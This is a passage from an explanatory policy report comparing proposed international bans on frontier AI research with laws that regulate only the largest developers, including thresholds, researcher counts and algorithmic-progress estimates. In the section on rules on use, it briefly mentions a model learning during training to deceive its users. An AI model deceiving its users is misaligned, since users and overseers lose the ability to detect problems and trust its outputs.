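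Under the later agreement, the answer depends on whether halving the computing counts as a "dramatic" reduction. At a threefold improvement each year, ordinary progress would achieve the same reduction in about seven and a half months, and an official could reasonably decide either way.

The agreement also permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, but only if the work does not advance general capabilities. If the three had developed their procedure for a model that reads X-rays, they would have needed to know whether it also improved chatbots, even though they might never have tested it on one.

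Officials would classify all restricted research as either "controlled" or "prohibited" ("banned" in the book's draft). Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to international review, and they would have to prevent prohibited research. Neither draft assigns any of the categories in the table to either class.

Governments would also have to stop people from helping with prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Article VIII lists these activities separately so that nobody can escape the rule by dividing the work between countries. For example, a company in one country might have an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. The article would restrict knowledge as well as research. If officials prohibited the three researchers' procedure, the team could not lawfully publish their ten pages of notes, and a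 professor could not teach the contents.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would interpret the categories, propose changes to them and answer researchers' questions. It would include a representative from each member government. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft instead has a council of fifteen countries that decides by majority if it can't reach consensus.

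### A small population of researchers

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, but Scher and colleagues think the small number of capable researchers partly makes up for this. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop. National agencies could get to know many of these people, explain the rules to them and notice when they changed jobs.

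The estimate starts with the people developers name as contributors to their models. Scher and colleagues counted 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and between 168 and 199 for each of three Chinese models. The total is 2,708. Some other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count contributors, so Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top companies at roughly 5,000.

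They think a few hundred of these people are critical. As evidence, they cite David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model.

Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and about a million work for the main companies that make AI hardware. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, judging by figures such as Hugging Face's 8 million users. The highest estimate is on the order of 100,000 times the lowest. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

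These numbers differ so much because they count different groups. A list of contributors shows who helped a large company build a model. It may include many people who never worked on new methods, and it omits anyone who invents a method elsewhere. The figure of 5,000 is therefore useful for planning how to monitor the leading companies, but it is little help in estimating how many small teams outside them could make a discovery. The three researchers might appear only in the count of conference visitors. The number of capable people would also grow as students learned the field, although the ban on teaching prohibited work would presumably slow this.

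The argument from small numbers also depends on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. According to IFP, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 that implied their companies were close to fully automating AI research. They wanted the US government to develop the ability to "pace" such research through international coordination, but did not ask for a research ban.

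Automation would make a register of human experts much less useful, because anyone with a capable enough model could run as many artificial researchers as their chips allowed. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors, which is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring people. He also concludes that once AI can do the work alone, a secret project would need only computing power, so secret data centres would become an even greater problem.

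### How much research a ban would deter

Supporters of a research ban don't expect everyone to obey it. *Why a research ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. Even so, it estimates that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest.

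Scher gives a more cautious estimate of a different quantity, the total effort put into frontier AI research. He expects a ban to reduce it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because researchers would risk punishment and possibly prison, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw their money. He calls the figure informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

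A reduction of this size could matter a great deal even if some research continued. Suppose progress slowed in exact proportion to effort. At the current threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall to 10^22, the level at which monitoring starts, in a little over four years. With a tenth of the effort, the same fall would take about 42 years, and with a hundredth, more than 400.

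Actual progress would probably slow by less than this. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing 90% of them might prevent less than 90% of the discoveries. Those who continued might be unusually capable or have government support. A single advance as large as the transformer would also remove 18 of the 42 years at once.

Deterrence would probably work best on established companies, which have investors, customers and thousands of employees who might report them. It should also work on most academics, and the three researchers would probably give up. Scher and colleagues assume that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, and suggest that governments start with rules on funding and publication.

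A team that cared more about its goal than about careers or prison might not obey restrictions on research. Scher expects academics and others with few resources to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware might be able to work on such an approach.

This is a serious weakness, because the authors fear a catastrophe that a single hidden team could cause. The ban has to slow progress enough that a hidden team still needs more chips than it can hide.

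### Objections and replies

Some of the most detailed criticism has come from people who share the authors' fear of superintelligence. One sympathetic reader summarized Article VIII as setting up a committee to decide what counts as research towards human-level AI, then banning whatever it chooses. An author of the agreement replied that the team did not have good answers about the article's details. Scher's 2026 paper on verification still does not settle which research governments should restrict.

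The proposal leaves so much to officials because, if an agreement prohibited only machine learning, researchers might develop some other kind of AI outside the definition. A committee that can revise the categories is an answer to Togelius's argument that researchers will switch methods. But researchers could not always tell in advance whether their work was legal, and an experiment that was legal when they planned it might be illegal when they ran it.

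Other critics would prefer AI development to continue slowly under international supervision. They argue that a research ban would hold back alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. More capable models could help with this research, both as assistants and as subjects for experiments, so ten years of work with weak models might achieve less than a few years with strong ones.

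Scher and colleagues reply that such a plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But they add that the first systems able to do the research might fail to solve the problem quickly, or might be impossible to trust, and they call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble". Their draft would allow exemptions for safety evaluations, some of which could otherwise break the ban on large training runs.

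They concede that the halt would also give up useful AI capabilities, but hope that the research rules would do negligible damage outside AI. This seems optimistic, since medical models can benefit from the same training improvements as chatbots.

Critics also complain that the agreement has no convincing exit plan. One reported that similar regimes often broke down in several war games he and his colleagues had run. The authors reply that they want governments to be able to maintain a halt for decades if necessary, and that leaders could choose a shorter one. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with a record of success over several years, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop the technology. MIRI's summary also includes a review conference every three years and a right to withdraw with twelve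 months' notice.

The halt could not end until alignment research had succeeded, but it might slow that research. The effect would depend largely on whether the Research Controls division classed experiments on capable models as controlled or prohibited.

The agreement would also give governments new power over scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian rulers could abuse the monitoring of researchers and chips. They argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Howard used a similar point about concentrated power to argue against licences for large developers. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Scher still warns that officials could misuse some verification methods to suppress legitimate research.

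The authors acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign such an agreement, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and advance notice of large training runs. International restrictions on research would come near the end of the sequence.

By the paper's own reasoning, the delay would make regulation harder. If negotiations took four years and methods kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. Governments would have to start with a much lower limit and therefore supervise many more people.

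## The case for regulating only the largest developers

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that deliberately leave small research teams mostly alone. The laws require companies that train very large models to plan for severe risks, publish information about the models and report accidents, but they don't restrict algorithms or research. Supporters of this approach accept much of what critics say about policing small teams. But they think the most serious new risks come from a few large companies, and that a government can supervise that few.

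### Why stop at the largest

Frontier AI systems cost so much that few companies can build them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count between five and ten such firms in the United States. Officials could know every one of these firms, so they would not have to search the country for hidden work.

Large firms can also afford to comply. If a safety plan, an outside audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.5% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research. It would be more than 1,800 times what the three researchers in the earlier example spent on their week of computing.

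Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators and officials to be short of time and technical skill for years, even if they have enough money. Each small company that a law covers diverts some of their attention from the developers with the most capable systems.

Another reason is that nobody yet knows how serious the risks are. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of a frontier AI law, at least for now, is to help governments and the public find out. The largest developers usually encounter new capabilities first, so their test results can give governments early warning of what smaller teams may be able to build later. California's legislators similarly wrote in the findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law, that they wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

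Supporters of this approach also argue against regulating only the uses of AI, because rules on use can burden far more people than rules on a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans or insurance. An employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also work poorly if a model learns during training to deceive people, because its users would have little ability to notice the problem and might be deceived themselves.

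Rules that cover only the largest developers could still be light or strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, and they don't choose between them.

### Four laws and their thresholds

| Law | Who has duties | Who has heavier duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP; the European Commission can designate others | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
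| California, SB 53 | Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | The same as California, but nationwide | "Large" and "very large" developers, which the bill defines by revenue and AI spending | Not passed; one sponsor is rewriting it |

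The EU AI Act covers smaller developers than the American laws do. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, though the Act relaxes several of them for models with openly published weights. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in this category, but its provider can argue that it doesn't belong there.

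The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users. A small company with an unusually capable model could therefore come under the heavier duties. But the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so the three researchers could test and publish their procedure freely.

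California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two levels of duties. Every "frontier developer" must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A "large frontier developer" must also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

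New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. After negotiations with the governor, legislators adopted California's scope, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's official statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

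Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "person" can be an individual, a company or a "group of persons acting in concert". The three researchers would therefore count as a person even if they never formed a company, and only their small amount of computing keeps them outside the law. The Act separately exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

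A small organisation that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have duties in New York, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. But the section on the attorney general's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, names only large developers. So the duties of smaller developers may be hard to enforce.

Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total computing power. But they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount on the model themselves. A small team that downloaded a very large model and retrained it with little computing power would therefore probably fall outside both laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications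 on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York.

Other states have copied this design. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315. Utah's HB 286 used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Utah bill failed in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

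### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets three levels. Developers and their affiliates add up their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months:

| Level | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
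| Large | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Also publish and follow a risk plan, register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee and hire an independent auditor each year |
| Very large | The same, plus revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Also give a government-licensed organisation continuing access to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate |

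The auditor checks each year whether a large developer follows its own plan. The licensed organisation checks whether a very large developer's plan and precautions are good enough, and reports at least every six months. The most intrusive duty therefore applies only to companies that can easily pay for it.

An earlier draft, from June, defined large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Measuring spending brings in some companies that have raised a lot of investment but have few customers so far. But the July bill requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would remain at the lowest level.

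Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. But the Secretary could not use this power against a small team whose dangerous model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

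The figures may change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. Politico reported that the new version adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own frontier safety duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan's 19 November outline would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not published the full text by the end of that month. This Congress ends in early January, so a bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

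### Measuring the model or the company

Supporters of regulating only the largest developers disagree about how to identify them. The American laws combine a compute threshold with thresholds on the organisation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for giving more weight to the organisation's characteristics.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to compute thresholds is that compute no longer tracks capability well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue, as Togelius does, that a company can combine many small models into one powerful system.

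Compute has also become harder to count. Developers once spent about 99% of a model's training compute on the initial phase, when it learns to predict text. By mid-2025, outside observers put the share of later training at 10% to 20% and expected it to grow. Legislators now have to decide whether to include:

- the computing that another model used to generate the training data
- runs that failed and had to restart, or experiments that brought no improvement
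- the computing that a model uses after release, if it keeps learning from its work

A company could also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then train a new model that stays under the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model counts because a covered model helped design it, and whether it matters if people did part of the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer these questions, but that different states would answer them differently. Companies would then have a reason to choose whichever method of counting exempted their models.

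A law that instead applied to any model that shows a dangerous ability would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Developers are often the only people in a position to find them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these problems by regulating the company. Their sample statute covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Research is covered if it expressly or foreseeably aims at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. It is about three times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for large developers, which averages $333 million a year.

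They compare AI with finance. US law regulates a new drug as a product, because the drug doesn't change after sale. It regulates a bank largely as an institution, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI systems are more like financial products, since developers keep altering them and new methods of attack keep appearing.

A rule on the company can also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful new algorithm so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be very difficult to write a law that identifies dangerous algorithms in advance, and warn that the attempt might reveal valuable secrets. A law on the company could require it to protect all its research, without officials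 having to say which parts are dangerous. If the three researchers worked at such a company, it would have to keep their ten pages of notes safe, but they could continue their work.

A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and employment law by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the tactic to be especially obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all count a developer's affiliates when they measure its revenue.

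### In defence of compute

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms because they give the threshold a limited role. Heim and Koessler, for example, want it only as a first filter, which can be useful even if it misjudges some models. Legislators can also fix some of the counting problems by careful drafting. SB 53 includes later training in the total, although its definition doesn't mention the computing used to generate data or in failed runs.

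Spending is hard to measure too. Companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so accountants would have to divide the cost between the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of covered research depends on what the work is meant to achieve, which leaves more room for dispute than a count of operations does. Outsiders can estimate the compute behind a large model from the hardware, but a private company's research budget may be secret.

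SB 53 gives some guidance on choosing a threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on advance notice and verification. A revenue threshold is simpler, but it can cover a company late. A company that first earned $500 million in 2026 would not become a large developer in California until January 2027.

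The strongest argument for keeping compute in the law is that a small company can train an important model, as DeepSeek did. But compute thresholds would probably have missed DeepSeek's R1 too. Bommasani and colleagues list R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built it on V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The extra training for R1 probably did not close either gap. In Europe, the Commission could have designated the model anyway, but the American texts contain no such power.

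Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds in general "imperfect but necessary". They recommend that legislators decide what a rule should achieve and then choose a measure that suits that goal. A duty to secure a company's research could depend on its spending, for example, while a duty to test a model could depend on compute. They also want a way to replace a measure that stops working, since changing the threshold's value may not be enough.

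As a compromise, a law could use compute to decide which companies it covers, and then regulate their conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, and California and New York have done something close to it. This approach keeps some of the difficulties of counting compute, but it covers a company with modest revenue that trains a very large model.

### The gap below the threshold

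One objection to regulating only the largest developers is that an exempt developer might produce a dangerous model. California's legislators concede this in the findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, a small firm that reached the frontier on a small budget would have no duties, however capable its model was. They do not discuss this case directly, but they regard the exemption of smaller companies as an advantage, and they expect the list of leading companies to change much more slowly than the models do.

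They discuss a related case, in which models well behind the frontier become good enough to help many people make biological weapons. If only a manageable number of firms could build such models, separate rules might cover them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on possessing or using the models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, but they admit that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining systems.

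They reply that rules on the largest developers would still be necessary, even if they were not enough, because the most advanced systems would keep producing new risks that governments would need to understand. This is persuasive when small teams trail the largest developers. If a large company discovers that its new model can help design a pathogen, and open models reach the same level some months later, officials have those months to prepare. They would have no such warning if a small team reached that capability first with a new method.

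Supporters of research restrictions would add that large companies also discover new methods, and that these laws do nothing to slow that work. A duty to protect algorithmic secrets would help only until others learned them. Anyone who believes that better algorithms will soon make home computers dangerous will find regulating only the largest developers far too weak. The approach suits people who think the danger will stay concentrated in large companies for some years, or that governments will notice in time if it spreads.

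Noticing in time is useful only if someone can then change the rule. The Commission can designate individual models and adjust the European threshold. California officials can recommend raising or lowering the state's threshold, but legislators have to pass the change. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could only raise them. This would prevent the steady expansion that critics of AI regulation fear, but if small models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law before the agency could act.

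### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Other critics think rules for the largest developers will help those developers. Howard made this argument against licences for frontier developers. Regulation often has fixed costs, and an established company can spread them over more sales.

Supporters of a high threshold reply that it puts more of the burden on large developers than on new ones. Under SB 53, a new company has no duties until it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and only light ones until its revenue passes $500 million, while its largest competitors have the full set from the start. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore expect a high threshold to reduce the pressure towards a concentrated market. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model, which is the kind of requirement Howard objected to most.

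This answers the charge for small teams, but less completely for a medium-sized company that hopes to catch up with the leaders. California's legislators note in SB 53 that the major developers had already published safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly requires what those companies were doing anyway. A challenger would have to build the same procedures while also trying to improve its models. The cost would probably be minor for a company with $500 million in revenue. It could matter more under the FRONTIER Act, where a company with just over $50 million in revenue could need a yearly audit, though the audit would be a small part of its budget because such a company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

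Large developers could also benefit less directly. Customers might treat a government-licensed assessment as a mark of quality that smaller competitors don't have. Officials who supervise fewer than ten companies depend on those companies for information, and may come to share their view of the industry. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this influence by requiring the assessing organisations to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence yet about its effect on competition.

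Having to follow many different laws may burden smaller companies more than any one threshold does. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules fall especially heavily on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He meant AI and online safety laws in general. But the frontier laws in California and New York use the same thresholds, so a company below 10^26 operations is exempt from both.

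## How few people and how little computing a frontier advance needs

How much computing a small AI team needs depends on its task. The team might invent a method, prove that the method works on large models, train its own frontier model, or build on a model someone else has trained. These tasks take anywhere from less than $100 to more than $100 million worth of computing. Critics of rules on algorithms say a few people with ordinary equipment can move AI forward, while supporters of rules on the largest developers say frontier AI takes a giant company. Both can be right, because they have different tasks in mind.

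### Inventing a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* offers the most direct evidence on invention. In it, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training. He started from two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models they built on. He counted only methods that the developers had used or cited as the inspiration for something they used.

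For each method, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including versions with one component removed at a time. He also recorded the capacity of the researchers' hardware. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The researchers trained each model on a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

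Half of Barnett's 36 methods took less than 10^21 FLOP, an amount of computing that costs about $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.2 × 10^15 operations a second, so they complete 10^21 FLOP in under four days, or about 700 chip-hours. The table gives the cost of some of his examples at the same rate and the number of authors on each paper.

| Method | Purpose | Authors | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s | Cost of the FLOP |
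|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts weights during training | 2 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 | $25 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 8 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 | $56 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the network stable | 2 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.1 | $190 |
| SwiGLU (2020) | Improves a calculation within each layer | 1 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.4 | $780 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Splits training across many chips | 12 | Negligible | 480 | Negligible |
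| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against data | 22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Not reported | $150,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a core calculation | 5 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | $870 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words at once | 5 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not reported | $540,000 |

A project with few authors can still use a lot of computing. Five people developed multi-token prediction, using more computing than went into any other method in the catalogue. Author lists also leave out many of the engineers who kept the machines and software running. Only seven of the 36 methods came from universities and most of the others came from companies, so a rule on large developers would already cover many of the small teams that have produced important methods.

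A quarter of the methods needed negligible FLOP. Most of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so the researchers only had to run a few steps and time them. But they sometimes needed many chips at once. Testing PTD-P took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Renting that many for an hour would cost less than $1,000, if a cloud company allowed so short a rental. A limit on hardware would have stopped this work, though a limit on total operations would not have.

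Barnett estimates that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A cap of eight H100s would have had about the same effect. The two caps would have ruled out different sets of methods, and by the figures in his appendix, only ten of the 36 innovations clearly needed both less than 10^21 FLOP and fewer than eight H100s. Ten is still a lot, given that no government has adopted a limit this strict.

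The estimate for eight H100s also depends heavily on older work. Thirteen of the papers don't report their hardware, including all eight from 2024. Seven of those eight used between 6.6 × 10^22 and 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s between eight months and almost four years.

Over the whole period, the FLOP needed for a new method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the growth. If these trends continue, the median method in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s running for a month. At the same rental price, that would cost about $1.4 million, which a start-up with investors could afford but three people using their own money could not.

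Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing the researchers used. They leave out failed experiments, earlier research that each method built on, and later work to confirm it on larger models. He also had no access to the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not study the training that follows pretraining. Counting failed experiments alone would still leave the cheapest methods inexpensive. If AdamW had taken a hundred times as much computing as its paper reports, that computing would have cost about $2,500.

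But the researchers may also have used more computing than they needed. It was plentiful when they worked, and a cap would push them to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett thinks a strict cap could also shift research towards methods that suit small models.

### Proving that it works at scale

The three researchers' procedure halves the computing needed for a small model, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt that such a saving carries over unchanged to a frontier model.

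Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only C ÷ f(C), a gain of f(C). Earlier studies usually treated the gain as one fixed number, such as two, for models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it depends on C.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Researchers later tried to account for this gain by taking a small modern transformer and removing its improvements one by one. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the transformer was 21.7 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The measured total was only 7.9 times, because the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, they could explain a gain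 of less than 100 times at small scale.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights. To match a mediocre transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing. To match a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Such a pattern appears when the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks as a power of compute, and shrinks faster under the new method. If the exponent is a for the old method and b for the new one, the gain is:

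f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

Here k is a constant. The gain grows with C if b is larger than a, and does not depend on C if a and b are equal.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the large training runs of 2023 and estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early transformer made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and everything else they included multiplied it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The first two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that developers with the most computing have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have.

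They also conclude that a method that looks modest, or even harmful, in small experiments might still be valuable on a large model. The three researchers can't tell from their week of tests whether their saving would grow, shrink or disappear at scale. A test with 10^23 FLOP would cost about $140,000 and take their eight chips roughly a year.

This evidence has weaknesses. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the study infers gains at up to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their study also doesn't cover methods introduced after 2023.

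A gain that grows with scale may still be large enough for a small team to notice. The same paper cites an earlier estimate that transformers were 20 to 50 times more efficient than LSTMs at around 10^19 FLOP, an amount of computing that costs about $14 at the rental price above. A team with one good machine could have seen that the transformer was a major advance, though it could not have seen how important the advance would become.

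Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed earlier work and ran some small tests of their own. They found that the largest advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. This is compatible with Barnett's result, because he counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method and left out the later derisking runs.

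If progress depends on scale, a limit on computing could slow the search for new methods as well as the training of large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models but suggests that developers may have chosen to look for methods that suited the ever larger models they were building. Under a cap, they might look for methods that work well on small hardware, as Barnett also expects. The cap would then encourage the kind of progress that is hardest for a regulator to control. Nobody has tested this, and past data can't settle it because the largest budgets grew throughout the period.

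### Training a frontier model

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 times as much computing as one of 10^21. At the same utilisation and price, it would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the final run made up just under a tenth of spending on research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be nearly $1.5 billion.

The teams are also larger. Even the shortest contributor list that Scher and colleagues counted had 168 names, so the lists are no evidence that a few dozen people could have done all the work.

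The computing needed for a fixed capability keeps falling, however, and a simple formula describes the fall:

C(t) = C0 ÷ g^t

If the compute that a capability needs falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C0 today will need C0/g^t in t years. The requirement falls tenfold in 2.1 years if g is 3, the figure in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and in one year if g is 10.

Recent estimates of g differ widely. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line gave a g of 16, and an average weighted by his own judgement gave 60. For the following year he expected about 20, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Ho's best guess in February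 2026 was about 10, with a range of 2 to 50.

Experiments on small models gave much lower figures. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each period between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

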